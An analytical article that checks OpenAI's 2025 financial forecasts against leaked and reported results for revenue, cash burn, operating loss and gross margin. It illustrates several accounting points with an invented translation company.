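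By early 2025 OpenAI expected agents to bring in $3 billion that year, almost a quarter of its expected revenue. SoftBank was planning to spend the same amount each year on OpenAI's agent products. This may be a coincidence, but OpenAI may well have been counting on SoftBank, one of its largest investors, for all of its agent revenue. According to Zitron, SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, less than a third of the planned sum. It is unclear how much of that was for agents.

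Total revenue still came in slightly above the forecast, so other products, most likely ChatGPT subscriptions, must have made up for any shortfall in agents. About 10 million people were paying for ChatGPT in autumn 2024, and about 35 million were by July 2025, according to ARY News. At the standard price of $20 a month, ignoring discounts and the $200 plan, 35 million subscribers would pay $8.4 billion a year. So by the middle of 2025, individual subscribers alone were paying at a faster rate than the $8 billion OpenAI had forecast from ChatGPT subscriptions for the year.

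Price rises do not seem to have contributed much to the revenue growth, which came mostly from selling more subscriptions. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's long-range forecast relied partly on charging more for ChatGPT, but the standard plan still cost $20 in July 2025.

OpenAI seems to have noticed the change during the year. Mordi reports that the forecasts from the third quarter of 2025 had more revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions and less from agents than earlier forecasts. The article is short and thinly sourced, but it fits the other evidence.

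However, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had missed several targets, and Chatly's *OpenAI Misses Revenue and User Targets* includes a yearly revenue target for ChatGPT among them. Two summaries of the Journal's report are more reliable, and neither mentions that target: Bloomberg's, in Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026), and Reuters', in The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. Both list a missed goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and several missed monthly sales targets in 2026. Altman and Friar called the Journal's report "ridiculous", but their statement was about buying computing capacity and did not deny missing the targets.

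If Chatly is right, the missed target was probably a newer, higher one. ChatGPT could easily have brought in more than the $8 billion OpenAI expected early in the year but less than it hoped for by autumn. The monthly sales misses concern 2026, as does the more recent shortfall of about 20 per cent in annualised revenue reported by trend's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* (2026), so neither is evidence about the 2025 forecasts.

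ChatGPT's business plans and other sales to businesses brought in $2 billion in 2025, about 15 per cent of revenue, according to the February 2026 update. This is the update's only firm figure for the actual mix. The update lists sales to developers separately and shows no revenue from hardware or "new products" until 2026, so the remaining $11 billion or so came from consumers and developers. If developers spent the $2 billion that OpenAI had forecast, consumers spent about $9 billion, and ChatGPT as a whole brought in roughly $11 billion instead of the forecast $8 billion.

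This estimate depends on an unverified figure for developers, and it probably overstates how badly agents did. OpenAI had planned to build Operator, its first agent, more deeply into ChatGPT. Revenue from anyone who subscribed to use an agent would then count as ChatGPT revenue rather than agent revenue.

Business customers' share of revenue has grown since then, reaching more than 40 per cent by spring 2026, according to The Next Web. That figure probably includes developers, since otherwise the share would have risen from 15 per cent within a few months.

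### What did Thrive's option do to the incentives?

Thrive Capital, a New York venture capital firm, put more than $1 billion into OpenAI's autumn 2024 funding round. According to The Star's *OpenAI sees $11.6 billion revenue next year*, Thrive was also the only investor with the right to invest another $1 billion in 2025 at the lower 2024 valuation if OpenAI reached a revenue goal.

Shares that cost Thrive $1 billion at the $150 billion valuation OpenAI sought in 2024 would have been worth up to $3.3 billion at the price of the employees' share sale a year later. The actual value would have been somewhat lower because OpenAI had issued new shares in the meantime.

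Tern, the invented translation company, can illustrate the effect on forecasting. Suppose Tern sells shares at a valuation of $1 billion and lets one investor buy another $10 million of them at the same price if Tern reaches a revenue goal. A year later Tern is worth $1.5 billion. If it has reached the goal, the investor pays $10 million for shares worth $15 million, at the expense of the other owners. Tern had forecast revenue of $80 million but brought in $100 million. If the goal had matched the forecast, the other owners would have lost $5 million. They would have lost nothing if the goal had been $110 million, because Tern would have missed it.

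Tern therefore wants a high goal and the investor wants a low one. If they base the goal on Tern's own forecast, Tern has another reason to forecast high, besides the usual one that it helps to justify a bigger valuation. The investor has some protection against exaggeration because it can wait for the results before it puts in the second sum. But if Tern had to hand over extra shares whenever it missed the goal, it would be safer to forecast low.

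Thrive's option probably had little influence on OpenAI. The extra $1 billion was small next to the $6.6 billion round, and the company had far more to gain from a high valuation than it could lose by selling Thrive cheap shares. The need to keep raising money was a stronger reason not to exaggerate. OpenAI went back to investors within months, and they would have noticed if revenue was falling behind the last forecast.

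Reuters did not report the size of the goal, and it is unclear whether Thrive used the option. The goal was probably not $11.6 billion of recognised revenue for 2025. OpenAI's revenue was nearly $2 billion in December, so it would have passed that total only in the second week of the month, leaving Thrive about three weeks to invest before the year ended. A lower goal, or one based on annualised revenue, would have made the option much more useful.

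## How close were the forecasts of losses and cash burn?

Both of OpenAI's published forecasts of its 2025 cash burn were within about 15 per cent of the actual figure. No outlet has published the operating loss that OpenAI expected for 2025, so the $20.92 billion operating loss in the leaked statements can't be compared with a forecast.

| Forecast round | Forecast cash burn, $ billion | Forecast error, per cent | Forecast operating loss |
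|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | none reported | – | none reported |
| Early 2025 | about 7 | +14 | none reported |
| Mid-2025 | 8.5 to 9 | −6 to −11 | none reported |

The errors assume that OpenAI actually burned $8 billion.

### How the cash forecast changed during the year

In February 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected its cash burn to grow from about $2 billion in 2024 to nearly $7 billion in 2025, in a passage quoted by Siegler, in *Microsoft Outsources OpenAI's Ambitions to SoftBank*. In April the same outlet gave a total of $46 billion for the next four years, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forecasts Spending Will Jump to $115 Billion Through 2029*. The early 2025 forecasts for 2025 to 2028 listed in The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* add up to the same total, which makes the $7 billion more credible:

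7 + 8 + 20 + 11 = 46

The cash burn forecast was off by 14 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the revenue forecast from the same round. But cash burn, like a loss, is the difference between two larger sums, so a small percentage error in either can produce a larger one in the result. Forecast revenue plus forecast cash burn gives a rough figure of $19.7 billion for what OpenAI expected to pay out in 2025. The actual figures add up to $21.1 billion, 7 per cent more.

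By September OpenAI had raised its forecast. Reuters reported the new figure as more than $8 billion, about $1.5 billion above the earlier one, which implies roughly $8.5 billion. The Decoder lists $9 billion in its table and "more than $8B" in its text. These figures are all consistent with a forecast between $8.5 billion and $9 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* reports that CNBC's sources also gave a target of $9 billion. That target matches what OpenAI told investors, unlike the $10 billion revenue target in the same report.

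OpenAI's forecast cash burn rose mainly because of the cost of training models. The company now expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025, about $2 billion more than it had budgeted, but had raised its revenue forecast by only about $300 million. The difference of about $1.7 billion is close to the increase in forecast burn.

OpenAI raised the forecast although it had burned relatively little cash so far. The Information put its cash burn for the first half of 2025 at $2.5 billion, and twice that would have been well below even the February forecast. OpenAI correctly expected to burn much more in the second half, when it burned about $5.5 billion. If it made the new forecast after the end of June, it was predicting a burn of $6 billion to $6.5 billion for the remaining six months, and the actual figure was 8 to 15 per cent lower. That would make the new forecast hardly more accurate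 than the February one, which covered almost the whole year.

None of the reports explains why cash burn came in below the higher forecast. Revenue was only $100 million above forecast, too little to account for the difference. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice when demand exceeded its expectations, which would have increased cash burn.

The timing of payments could explain the entire miss on cash burn. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. If it had paid $1 billion of that in December, its cash burn would have been $9 billion, and the forecast would have been exactly right or slightly low. It is unclear how much OpenAI had planned to owe by then.

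### Is the $8 billion reliable?

The unaudited $8 billion figure comes from the financial forecasts that The Information saw in February 2026 and from CNBC's unnamed sources. The audited statements should include a cash flow statement, but no outlet appears to have published it. When Zitron reported on the leak in June, he planned to publish more detail from the documents within a month.

The Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* also gives a figure of $8 billion, which one source described as OpenAI's loss excluding the revaluation charge and other non-cash expenses, such as stock-based compensation and computing credits from Microsoft. A loss adjusted this way is close to cash burn, but it would not normally include server purchases, for example, or reflect late payment of bills. The source may have been describing cash burn in other words, so the article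 is weak support for the cash burn figure.

Another way to estimate a company's cash burn for a year is to add the money it raised from investors and lenders to the cash it held at the start, then subtract the cash it held at the end. This doesn't work for OpenAI because published figures for its cash at the end of 2025 differ by about $15 billion, almost twice the cash burn being checked. Zitron reports just over $50 billion of assets, almost half of it in cash, which is a little under $25 billion if "half" is meant literally. The Decoder gives roughly $40 billion in cash and cash equivalents. The higher figure may include short-term investments such as government bonds, which a company can sell quickly but usually lists separately.

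Late in 2025 Zitron argued that OpenAI had burned $4.1 billion more than had been reported. He was probably adding this to the $2.5 billion then known for the first half, since the full-year figure of $8 billion was not yet public. That would make $6.6 billion by the end of September, which is compatible with $8 billion for the year. If the $4.1 billion came on top of the $8 billion instead, the total would be $12.1 billion and the error in the early 2025 forecast would be +73 per cent.

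Rounding also affects these comparisons. If the $8 billion figure was rounded from anything between $7.5 billion and $8.5 billion, the error in the early 2025 forecast was between +7 and +21 per cent, and the error in the mid-2025 forecast was between zero and −17 per cent. So OpenAI almost certainly burned more cash in 2025 than it expected in February, but it may have met its later forecast almost exactly.

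A public S-1 would settle this, since it has to contain audited cash flow statements, but it may not appear before 2027.

### Did OpenAI forecast its 2025 loss?

In October 2024, The Information published the most detailed loss projections from that autumn. Under these projections, OpenAI's loss would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to as much as $14 billion in 2026. Its losses from 2023 to 2028 would total $44 billion, and it would make a profit of $14 billion in 2029. All of these figures exclude stock-based compensation, and none is for 2025 alone. The documents that the New York Times reviewed had a revenue forecast for 2025, but Ma and the newspaper give a loss only for 2024.

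The published figures don't determine the forecast loss for 2025. Subtracting the losses of $5 billion for 2024 and $14 billion for 2026 from the $44 billion total leaves $25 billion for 2023, 2025, 2027 and 2028 together. A 2025 loss of $6 billion or $12 billion would fit, as would $9.5 billion, the midpoint between the 2024 and 2026 losses.

The projections suggest that OpenAI expected to lose less than $14 billion in 2025, excluding stock-based compensation. The Information wrote, in a passage quoted by Siegler, that losses could rise "as high as $14 billion in 2026", which implies that 2026 would be the worst year. OpenAI's actual 2025 loss on that basis was probably above $14 billion. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion, so stock-based compensation would have to exceed $6.9 billion to bring the loss below $14 billion. Zitron puts stock-based compensation at only $2.5 billion for the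 first half of the year, so it would have had to rise by more than three-quarters in the second half.

OpenAI therefore probably lost more in 2025 than it had expected to lose in any single year. This is the best available evidence that its autumn 2024 loss forecast was too optimistic, but it doesn't show the percentage error. The conclusion also assumes that the forecast left out only stock-based compensation, which is not certain.

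The documents also contained a more flattering profit figure, which OpenAI emphasised. The journalist 许, in a Chinese-language summary of The Information's article, writes that it left out billions of dollars a year in training costs. On that measure, the company expected to be profitable in 2026. Siegler instead understood the measure as spreading the cost of training over several years. Either way, a 2025 forecast on that basis would not help in judging the operating loss, which includes the full cost of training.

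PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mistakenly implies that the forecast loss for 2025 was roughly $5 billion. It presents the October 2024 projections as new and describes the $14 billion as about three times the early estimates for 2025, but the original comparison was with 2024. It makes the same mistake with revenue, giving $4 billion for 2025. A reader who relied on the $5 billion figure would conclude that OpenAI's 2025 loss exceeded the forecast by more than 300 per cent.

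The $5 billion forecast is almost the same as the audited net loss attributable to OpenAI for 2024, $5.09 billion, but the match is probably a coincidence, so it is not good evidence that OpenAI predicted its losses accurately. The forecast left out stock-based compensation. The audited figure includes it, but leaves out $3.74 billion of the loss that the accounts assigned to other holders.

### What about the $9 billion "net loss"?

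The closest thing to a published loss forecast for 2025 is in the mid-2025 documents. Smith reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $22 billion against $13 billion in sales, for a "net loss" of $9 billion. This figure is very likely the cash burn forecast, because The Decoder, citing The Information, lists $9 billion as cash burn and the two outlets were evidently describing the same set of forecasts. Smith writes that OpenAI expected to burn cash equal to 57 per cent of its revenue in both 2026 and 2027. The Decoder's figures work out to 57 per cent for 2026 ($17 billion of cash burn on $30 billion of revenue) and 58 per cent for 2027 ($35 billion on $60 billion).

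The $9 billion is also unlikely to be a net loss. Zitron gives a net loss of $13.5 billion for the first half of 2025, so OpenAI would have needed a $4.5 billion profit in the second half to end the year with a $9 billion loss.

OpenAI forecast operating losses in these documents, at least for later years. Smith gives a forecast operating loss of about $74 billion for 2028, compared with forecast cash burn of $47 billion. The documents very probably included an operating loss forecast for 2025 too, but nobody has reported it. The 2028 figures show that OpenAI told investors to expect operating losses far above its cash burn, so a large gap between the 2025 cash forecast and the audited operating loss is not a sign that it misled them.

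### Why the choice of measure changes the verdict

This table compares the $9 billion cash forecast with four figures for 2025. Only the first comparison is valid.

| Result for 2025 | $ billion | Difference from $9 billion, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Cash burn | 8 | −11 |
| Operating loss | 20.92 | +132 |
| Total costs | 34.00 | +278 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 38.53 | +328 |

With the early 2025 forecast of $7 billion, the operating loss looks even worse, at almost three times the forecast.

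The wording of the coverage makes these figures easy to confuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* uses "burned" for total costs, which include non-cash costs and are counted before subtracting revenue. PYMNTS writes that OpenAI spent $8 billion in 2025, less than its target, while the Financial Times headline puts spending at $34 billion.

Quoting only the cash figures is misleading in the other direction. They suggest that OpenAI kept its spending slightly below plan, but they leave out costs that it paid in shares or had not yet paid. Suppose that Tern, the invented translation company, correctly forecast its cash burn of $15 million but then hired extra engineers and paid them $20 million entirely in shares. Its operating loss would rise from $70 million to $90 million, while its cash burn would still be $15 million. The cash forecast would look perfect even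 though Tern had badly misjudged its costs.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, whose operating loss was $12.9 billion larger than its reported cash burn. Or the company may have predicted that difference accurately in a forecast that only its investors have seen.

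## Why was the operating loss so much larger than the cash burn?

OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was $12.9 billion larger than its reported cash burn, and pay in shares accounts for a little under half of the difference. The rest probably includes unpaid bills, computing credits from Microsoft and interest on the company's cash. Most of these amounts would be in the cash flow statement, which is unpublished. The table lists the steps from operating loss to cash burn, with a minus sign for items that reduce cash burn.

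| Step | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
| Stock-based compensation | about −6.0 |
| Increase in unpaid bills from Microsoft | unknown, probably 0 to −3.6 |
| Interest and other items, net | unknown, perhaps up to −2.1 |
| Microsoft computing credits | unknown |
| Customer payments received in advance | unknown |
| Shares given for acquisitions | unknown |
| Servers and other equipment (purchases minus depreciation) | unknown, probably positive |
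| Cash burn | about 8 |

Only stock-based compensation has a published figure for the whole year. Subtracting it from the gap leaves $6.9 billion unexplained. If the unpaid bills and the interest line both count in full, the unexplained amount falls to about $1.2 billion, plus whatever OpenAI spent on equipment.

The $6 billion figure for stock-based compensation comes from the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Fortune (2026) cites an average of $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the total at 46.2 per cent of revenue. That percentage suggests that the figure is a forecast, because $6 billion is 46.2 per cent of the $13.0 billion of revenue that OpenAI expected in summer 2025, but 45.9 per cent of the audited $13.07 billion. The actual cost may have been somewhat different.

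**Unpaid bills** may explain part of the gap. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, according to Zitron. Only the increase during the year counts toward the gap, and the amount owed at the start is unknown. If it was $1 billion, late payment would explain $2.64 billion. Some of the debt may be Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which counts as a cost as soon as OpenAI makes the sale. Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft* describes an arrangement that defers part of these payments to later years, but it is unclear how much was deferred in 2025.

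An investor can provide computing credits instead of money. When OpenAI uses these credits, it records the cost of the computing but pays no cash. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion of funding and had provided $11.6 billion by the end of September 2025, according to a Microsoft filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. By the end of December, the amount provided had risen to only $11.7 billion, according to Game Industry Library (2026). So Microsoft can't have granted many new credits under this commitment in the last quarter of 2025, though OpenAI may have been using up older ones.

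**Payments in advance.** Monthly subscriptions would have contributed little to the gap, because a customer who pays monthly has, on average, half a month of prepaid service left. If all of OpenAI's revenue had come from monthly subscriptions, the prepaid amount would have grown from about $0.2 billion to $1 billion over the year. Annual plans and large business contracts could have added more.

When a company buys another with its own shares, it usually records most of the price as an asset, so that part doesn't add to the operating loss. The main exceptions are shares that the sellers receive only if they stay on as employees and, in some cases, unfinished research. Even a large acquisition might therefore explain very little of the gap.

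Interest brings in cash but is not counted in the operating loss. *OpenAI Made More Money in the First Six Months of the Year* (Shibu, 2025) puts OpenAI's cash and securities at $17.5 billion in mid-2025. At 4 per cent, that would earn $700 million a year. The $2.1 billion in the table is much larger, so it probably includes other gains, some of which may not have been in cash.

Only $9.6 billion of the $17.5 billion was cash, according to Zitron. The rest was presumably securities, which are the most likely reason that figures for OpenAI's year-end cash conflict.

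### The first half of 2025

The best partial breakdown comes from the first-half 2025 results that OpenAI disclosed to shareholders. Digitimes' *OpenAI posts US$7.8b operating loss despite US$4.3b revenue in 1H25* gives the operating loss, and the other first-half figures come from The Information's reporting. The second-half column is the full-year figure minus the first half, so it mixes audited and unaudited numbers.

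| $ billion | First half | Second half | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.3 | 8.8 | 13.07 |
| Operating loss | 7.8 | 13.1 | 20.92 |
| Stock-based compensation | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Cash burn | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Gap not explained by stock-based compensation | 2.8 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half, about $2 billion on sales and marketing and a little over $2.5 billion on cost of revenue. The Information noted that some of the largest expenses, including stock payments to employees, used no cash.

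The net loss for the half was $13.5 billion, or $5.7 billion more than the operating loss. Revaluing investors' convertible interests was probably the main reason, as it was for the full year.

The unexplained part of the gap was about a third of the operating loss in both halves of 2025 and in the first quarter of 2026. In that quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion and reportedly burned $3.7 billion, a gap of $5.6 billion. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of −122 per cent for the quarter, which is a loss of nearly $7 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion. If the adjustment removes only stock-based compensation, that compensation accounts for about $2.3 billion of the gap and roughly $3.3 billion is unexplained.

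A gap this steady more likely comes from OpenAI regularly recording costs well before it pays them than from a single event, such as a large acquisition. New credits from Microsoft are a poor explanation for the gap in the 2026 quarter, because Microsoft's total funding rose by only $0.1 billion, to $11.8 billion, according to Bubbles.

### What was the "$8 billion loss"?

The Financial Times's source said OpenAI lost about $8 billion in 2025, excluding the revaluation charge and other non-cash items. The $8 billion could be the attributable net loss without the charge, the cash burn, or a separate figure of about the same size.

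Ars Technica's *Leaked financial docs show OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a year* takes it to be the net loss without the charge, and so does *Credit Where Credit Is Due*. The arithmetic looks convincing, in billions of dollars:

38.5 − 30 = 8.5

But the $8 billion also excludes stock-based compensation and Microsoft computing credits, as The Energy Mag and ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) both report. Subtracting $6 billion of stock-based compensation from the $8.5 billion would leave only $2.5 billion.

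The subtraction also takes the whole revaluation charge from only OpenAI's part of the loss. The $38.5 billion excludes $21.8 billion of losses assigned to other holders, who presumably bore some of the charge too, so subtracting all of it removes too much. With the $41.55 billion charge from the leaked statements, the same method would give OpenAI a profit of $3 billion, which makes no sense given its $20.9 billion operating loss.

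A consistent calculation starts from the net loss before the accounts divide it among the owners:

60.35 − 41.55 − 6.0 = 12.8

Explaining the remaining gap to $8 billion would take another $4.8 billion of non-cash costs, such as computing credits and equipment depreciation. That is possible, but no published figure confirms it.

The source was most likely referring loosely to the cash burn, which The Information had reported as $8 billion four months earlier. A true adjusted loss would match that figure only if late payments and equipment purchases roughly cancelled out, which is possible.

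Later reports added to the confusion between operating loss and cash burn. Virtual Uncle's *OpenAI “Lost” $38.5 Billion Last Year* calls the $8 billion the "true" cash loss. It also states that removing the $41.55 billion charge from the $38.5 billion net loss gives the operating loss of $20.92 billion, which is arithmetically impossible.

*Credit Where Credit Is Due* calculates that the loss without the charge grew by roughly 60 per cent in 2025, by comparing the $8 billion with the 2024 attributable net loss of $5.09 billion, which includes stock-based compensation. The operating loss, which is defined the same way in both years, grew by 138 per cent.

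### What did Microsoft's filings imply?

Readers of Microsoft's accounts could see in autumn 2025 that OpenAI's net loss was far larger than its cash burn. Microsoft used the equity method for its stake, so each quarter it recorded its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own results. Outsiders could divide that share by the size of the stake to estimate OpenAI's total loss. For example, if an investor owned a quarter of Tern, the invented translation company, and recorded a $30 million share of its net loss, a reader could work out that Tern's net loss was $120 million.

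Microsoft (2025) reported net income of $27.7 billion for the quarter to September 2025, or $30.8 billion without OpenAI. The effect of $3.1 billion was almost six times as large as a year earlier, when it was $523 million. Before tax, the charge was evidently the $4.1 billion cited in Deep News' *Microsoft's Financial Report Suggests OpenAI May Have Incurred $12 Billion Loss*. Firoz Valliji, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, used Microsoft's 32.5 per cent stake to estimate OpenAI's loss for the quarter, in billions of dollars:

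4.1 ÷ 0.325 = 12.6

Windows Central's lower estimate of $11.5 billion matches the after-tax effect divided by 27 per cent, Microsoft's stake after OpenAI's restructuring. Valliji's method is better because OpenAI restructured in October, after the quarter had ended, and because Microsoft's tax bill doesn't affect OpenAI's loss.

When an analyst asked about the increase on Microsoft's earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood replied that it was entirely due to Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*. Microsoft's earlier annual report, for the year to June 2025, had $4.7 billion of "other" expenses, mostly losses on investments of this kind, but did not connect them to OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*.

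The implied loss for one quarter was larger than the $8.5 billion to $9 billion that OpenAI expected to burn in all of 2025. Zitron argued that this was stronger evidence than leaked figures because it came from a US regulatory filing. He was right about that, but he treated the loss as if it had all come from running the business. He added about $3.3 billion of revenue to the loss and concluded that OpenAI's operations had cost more than $15 billion in three months.

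The audited figures make this very unlikely. OpenAI's total costs for the second half of 2025 were about $21.9 billion. If $15 billion of that had fallen between July and September, less than $7 billion would remain for the last quarter, and costs would have had to more than double to reach their early 2026 level of $15 billion. If the second-half operating loss was split evenly between the two quarters, about $6 billion of Valliji's $12.6 billion came from outside operations, most likely from the revaluation of investors' rights. Microsoft's filings therefore gave a good early indication of OpenAI's net loss, but not of its spending.

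Microsoft's figures soon stopped being useful even for estimating OpenAI's net loss. For the next quarter, Microsoft reported a $7.6 billion gain from OpenAI. The restructuring had reduced Microsoft's percentage stake but increased the stake's book value, and Microsoft recorded the increase as a gain. Dividing that gain by 27 per cent would give OpenAI a profit of $28 billion for the quarter, when it was losing billions.

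### Which loss should investors use?

The argument for judging OpenAI by its cash burn is that the company can keep going for as long as it has money. PitchBook argues that OpenAI's $852 billion valuation depends on the business generating more cash than it uses before its infrastructure commitments peak. On this view, a revaluation of investors' rights is irrelevant, and pay in shares matters much less than pay in cash. The $6 billion of shares also diluted existing owners fairly little, since it was 1.2 per cent of the company at the $500 billion valuation of the employees' share sale.

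The argument for judging OpenAI by its operating loss is that its staff and computing cost the same however it pays for them. The Israeli business site CTech emphasises that stock-based compensation both widens the operating loss and dilutes existing shareholders. Leaving it out also improves OpenAI's results more than other companies'. The Decoder puts average stock-based compensation at 18 technology companies at about 6 per cent of revenue, compared with 46 per cent at OpenAI. If employees had insisted on cash instead of shares, OpenAI would have burned about $14 billion in 2025, and it still has to pay the bills it postponed. Garfinkle thought the costs and operating losses looked bad by any normal accounting rules, though investors learned little new from them.

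Using either operating loss or cash burn consistently is better than mixing them. Cape Fear Advisors divides roughly $25 billion of cash by the operating loss and concludes that OpenAI had enough money left for about a year at the end of 2025. At the 2025 rate of cash burn, the money would have lasted three years. The one-year estimate is reasonable only because OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion or more in 2026.

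OpenAI now gives investors an adjusted operating loss, which falls between the operating loss and the cash burn. For the third quarter of 2026 it was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of stock-based compensation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives the same $10.9 billion as the company's operating losses, without the word "adjusted". Three weeks later, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, by the same writer, gives $13.5 billion. The second figure includes the stock-based compensation, but a reader of both articles could easily think that OpenAI's losses had jumped.

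## Which costs did OpenAI misjudge?

OpenAI clearly misjudged two of its 2025 costs. Running its models for users cost about $1.7 billion more than its margin target allowed, and by mid-year it had raised its training budget by about $2 billion. For most other costs, either the forecast or the result is unpublished.

| Cost, $ billion | Forecast for 2025 | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Running models for users | about 7.0, implied by the margin target | about 8.8, implied by the adjusted margin |
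| Training models | about 7 in early 2025, over 9 in mid-2025 | none published |
| Research computing | none reported | none published |
| Staff, without pay in shares | 2 in autumn 2024 | none published, perhaps 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Data | none reported | none published |
| Sales and marketing | none reported | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | none reported | 1.57 |

The leaked statements don't list training, research computing, staff and data costs separately. Most of this spending is presumably included in the $19.18 billion for research and development, and no forecast of that total is public.

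### The gross margin miss

OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025, although the company had forecast 46 per cent, according to The Information. The shortfall of 13 percentage points, applied to the year's revenue, comes to this in billions of dollars:

0.13 × 13.07 = 1.70

OpenAI's target margin of 46 per cent would have allowed about $7.0 billion for running the models, based on the $13 billion of revenue it expected in mid-2025. The actual cost was about $8.8 billion, 25 per cent more. It is unclear when OpenAI set the target. If it did so in autumn 2024, when it expected less revenue, the cost was 40 per cent more than the target allowed.

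Inference costs quadrupled in 2025, according to The Decoder, while revenue grew 3.5-fold. Costs rose partly because OpenAI had to buy expensive computing at short notice to meet unexpected demand.

Buying computing at short notice can hurt a company even when its sales are going well. For example, Tern, the invented translation company, forecast revenue of $80 million and reserved $40 million of computing, which would have given it a gross margin of 50 per cent. Demand was higher than expected, and revenue reached $100 million. The extra computing would have cost $10 million if Tern had reserved it in advance, but at short notice it cost $20 million. The extra sales therefore added nothing to Tern's gross profit, which stayed at $40 million, and its gross margin fell to 40 per cent.

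OpenAI's high revenue and low margin probably had the same cause, but the extra revenue was far too small to explain the whole shortfall in gross profit. Revenue was at most about $100 million above the mid-2025 forecast, while gross profit was $4.3 billion instead of $6.0 billion. Even if revenue had only matched the autumn 2024 forecast, a 46 per cent margin would have produced about $1 billion more gross profit than OpenAI made.

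Much of the unexpected demand therefore probably brought in no extra money. It could have come from free users, or from subscribers who used ChatGPT more for the same monthly fee. Heavier use per person seems likelier than a surge in users, since OpenAI missed its goal of one billion weekly users. Video is one expensive use. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2 model cost the company about $250 million.

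### Why do the leaked statements imply 43 per cent?

The revenue and cost of revenue in the leaked statements give a much higher gross margin for 2025:

(13.07 − 7.5) ÷ 13.07 × 100 = 43 per cent

OpenAI also tracks a "compute margin", which Fortune (2025) describes as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years* gives the figures in the table.

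| Measure | Costs subtracted from revenue | 2024, per cent | 2025, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute margin | computing for paying users | 52 (end of year) | 70 (October) |
| Stated gross margin | cost of revenue in the accounts | 28 | 43 |
| Adjusted gross margin | OpenAI's own definition, apparently including free users' computing | 40 | 33 |

The stated margin rose by 15 points in 2025, while the adjusted margin fell by 7. Only the adjusted margin is comparable with the 46 per cent target. OpenAI would appear to have missed the target by only 3 points on the stated margin, and to have easily beaten it on the compute margin.

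An adjusted margin of 33 per cent implies costs of about $8.8 billion, which is $1.3 billion more than the cost of revenue in the accounts. OpenAI hasn't published its definition of the adjusted margin, so the source of the difference is uncertain. For 2024, by contrast, an adjusted margin of 40 per cent implies costs of $2.2 billion, which is less than the $2.65 billion in the accounts. The definition therefore probably leaves out some costs and adds others.

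The adjusted margin plausibly leaves out Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. Sevilla and colleagues note that US accounting rules would normally include this share in cost of revenue. Removing the $494 million that Microsoft received for 2024 from that year's cost of revenue gives a margin of 42 per cent, close to the adjusted 40 per cent. The most likely addition to cost of revenue is computing for free users that the accounts record elsewhere.

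It is also hard to tell from newer figures whether the gross margin has improved. 龙's *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* reports a margin of 39 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, up from 33 per cent a year earlier but below the 43 per cent in the accounts for 2025.

### Where is the cost of serving free users?

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Citing The Information, Sevilla and colleagues put the cost of serving paying users at about $4.5 billion, out of more than $8 billion spent on inference in 2025. That leaves nearly $4 billion for free users. PitchBook (2026) estimates that free users cost only $2.9 billion and includes this in the costs used to calculate the 33 per cent margin.

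Sacra's *OpenAI*, a company profile, puts total inference costs at $8.4 billion. This is $0.9 billion more than the cost of revenue in the accounts, so if Sacra's figure is right, some inference costs must be recorded under another line.

Free access to ChatGPT attracts future subscribers, so OpenAI could count some of the cost of providing it as sales and marketing. The Information reports that some AI startups record part of their inference this way, which makes their gross margins look better. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI does too, because its reported sales and marketing costs rose from $300 million in all of 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025.

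That jump is weaker evidence than it looks, because the $300 million probably leaves out the pay of sales staff. It comes from a breakdown that listed salaries separately, and the audited figure for 2024 is $1.11 billion.

Microsoft's charges are a better guide, and they suggest that most of the computing for free users is not in sales and marketing. Microsoft charged OpenAI only $527 million in that category. If sales and marketing included nearly $4 billion of computing for free users, other suppliers would have had to provide about $3.4 billion of it, but all the non-Microsoft costs in cost of revenue total only $1.45 billion. The Information also reported in April 2026, in a passage quoted in the comments on Obsolete, that OpenAI includes free users' inference in cost of revenue by default.

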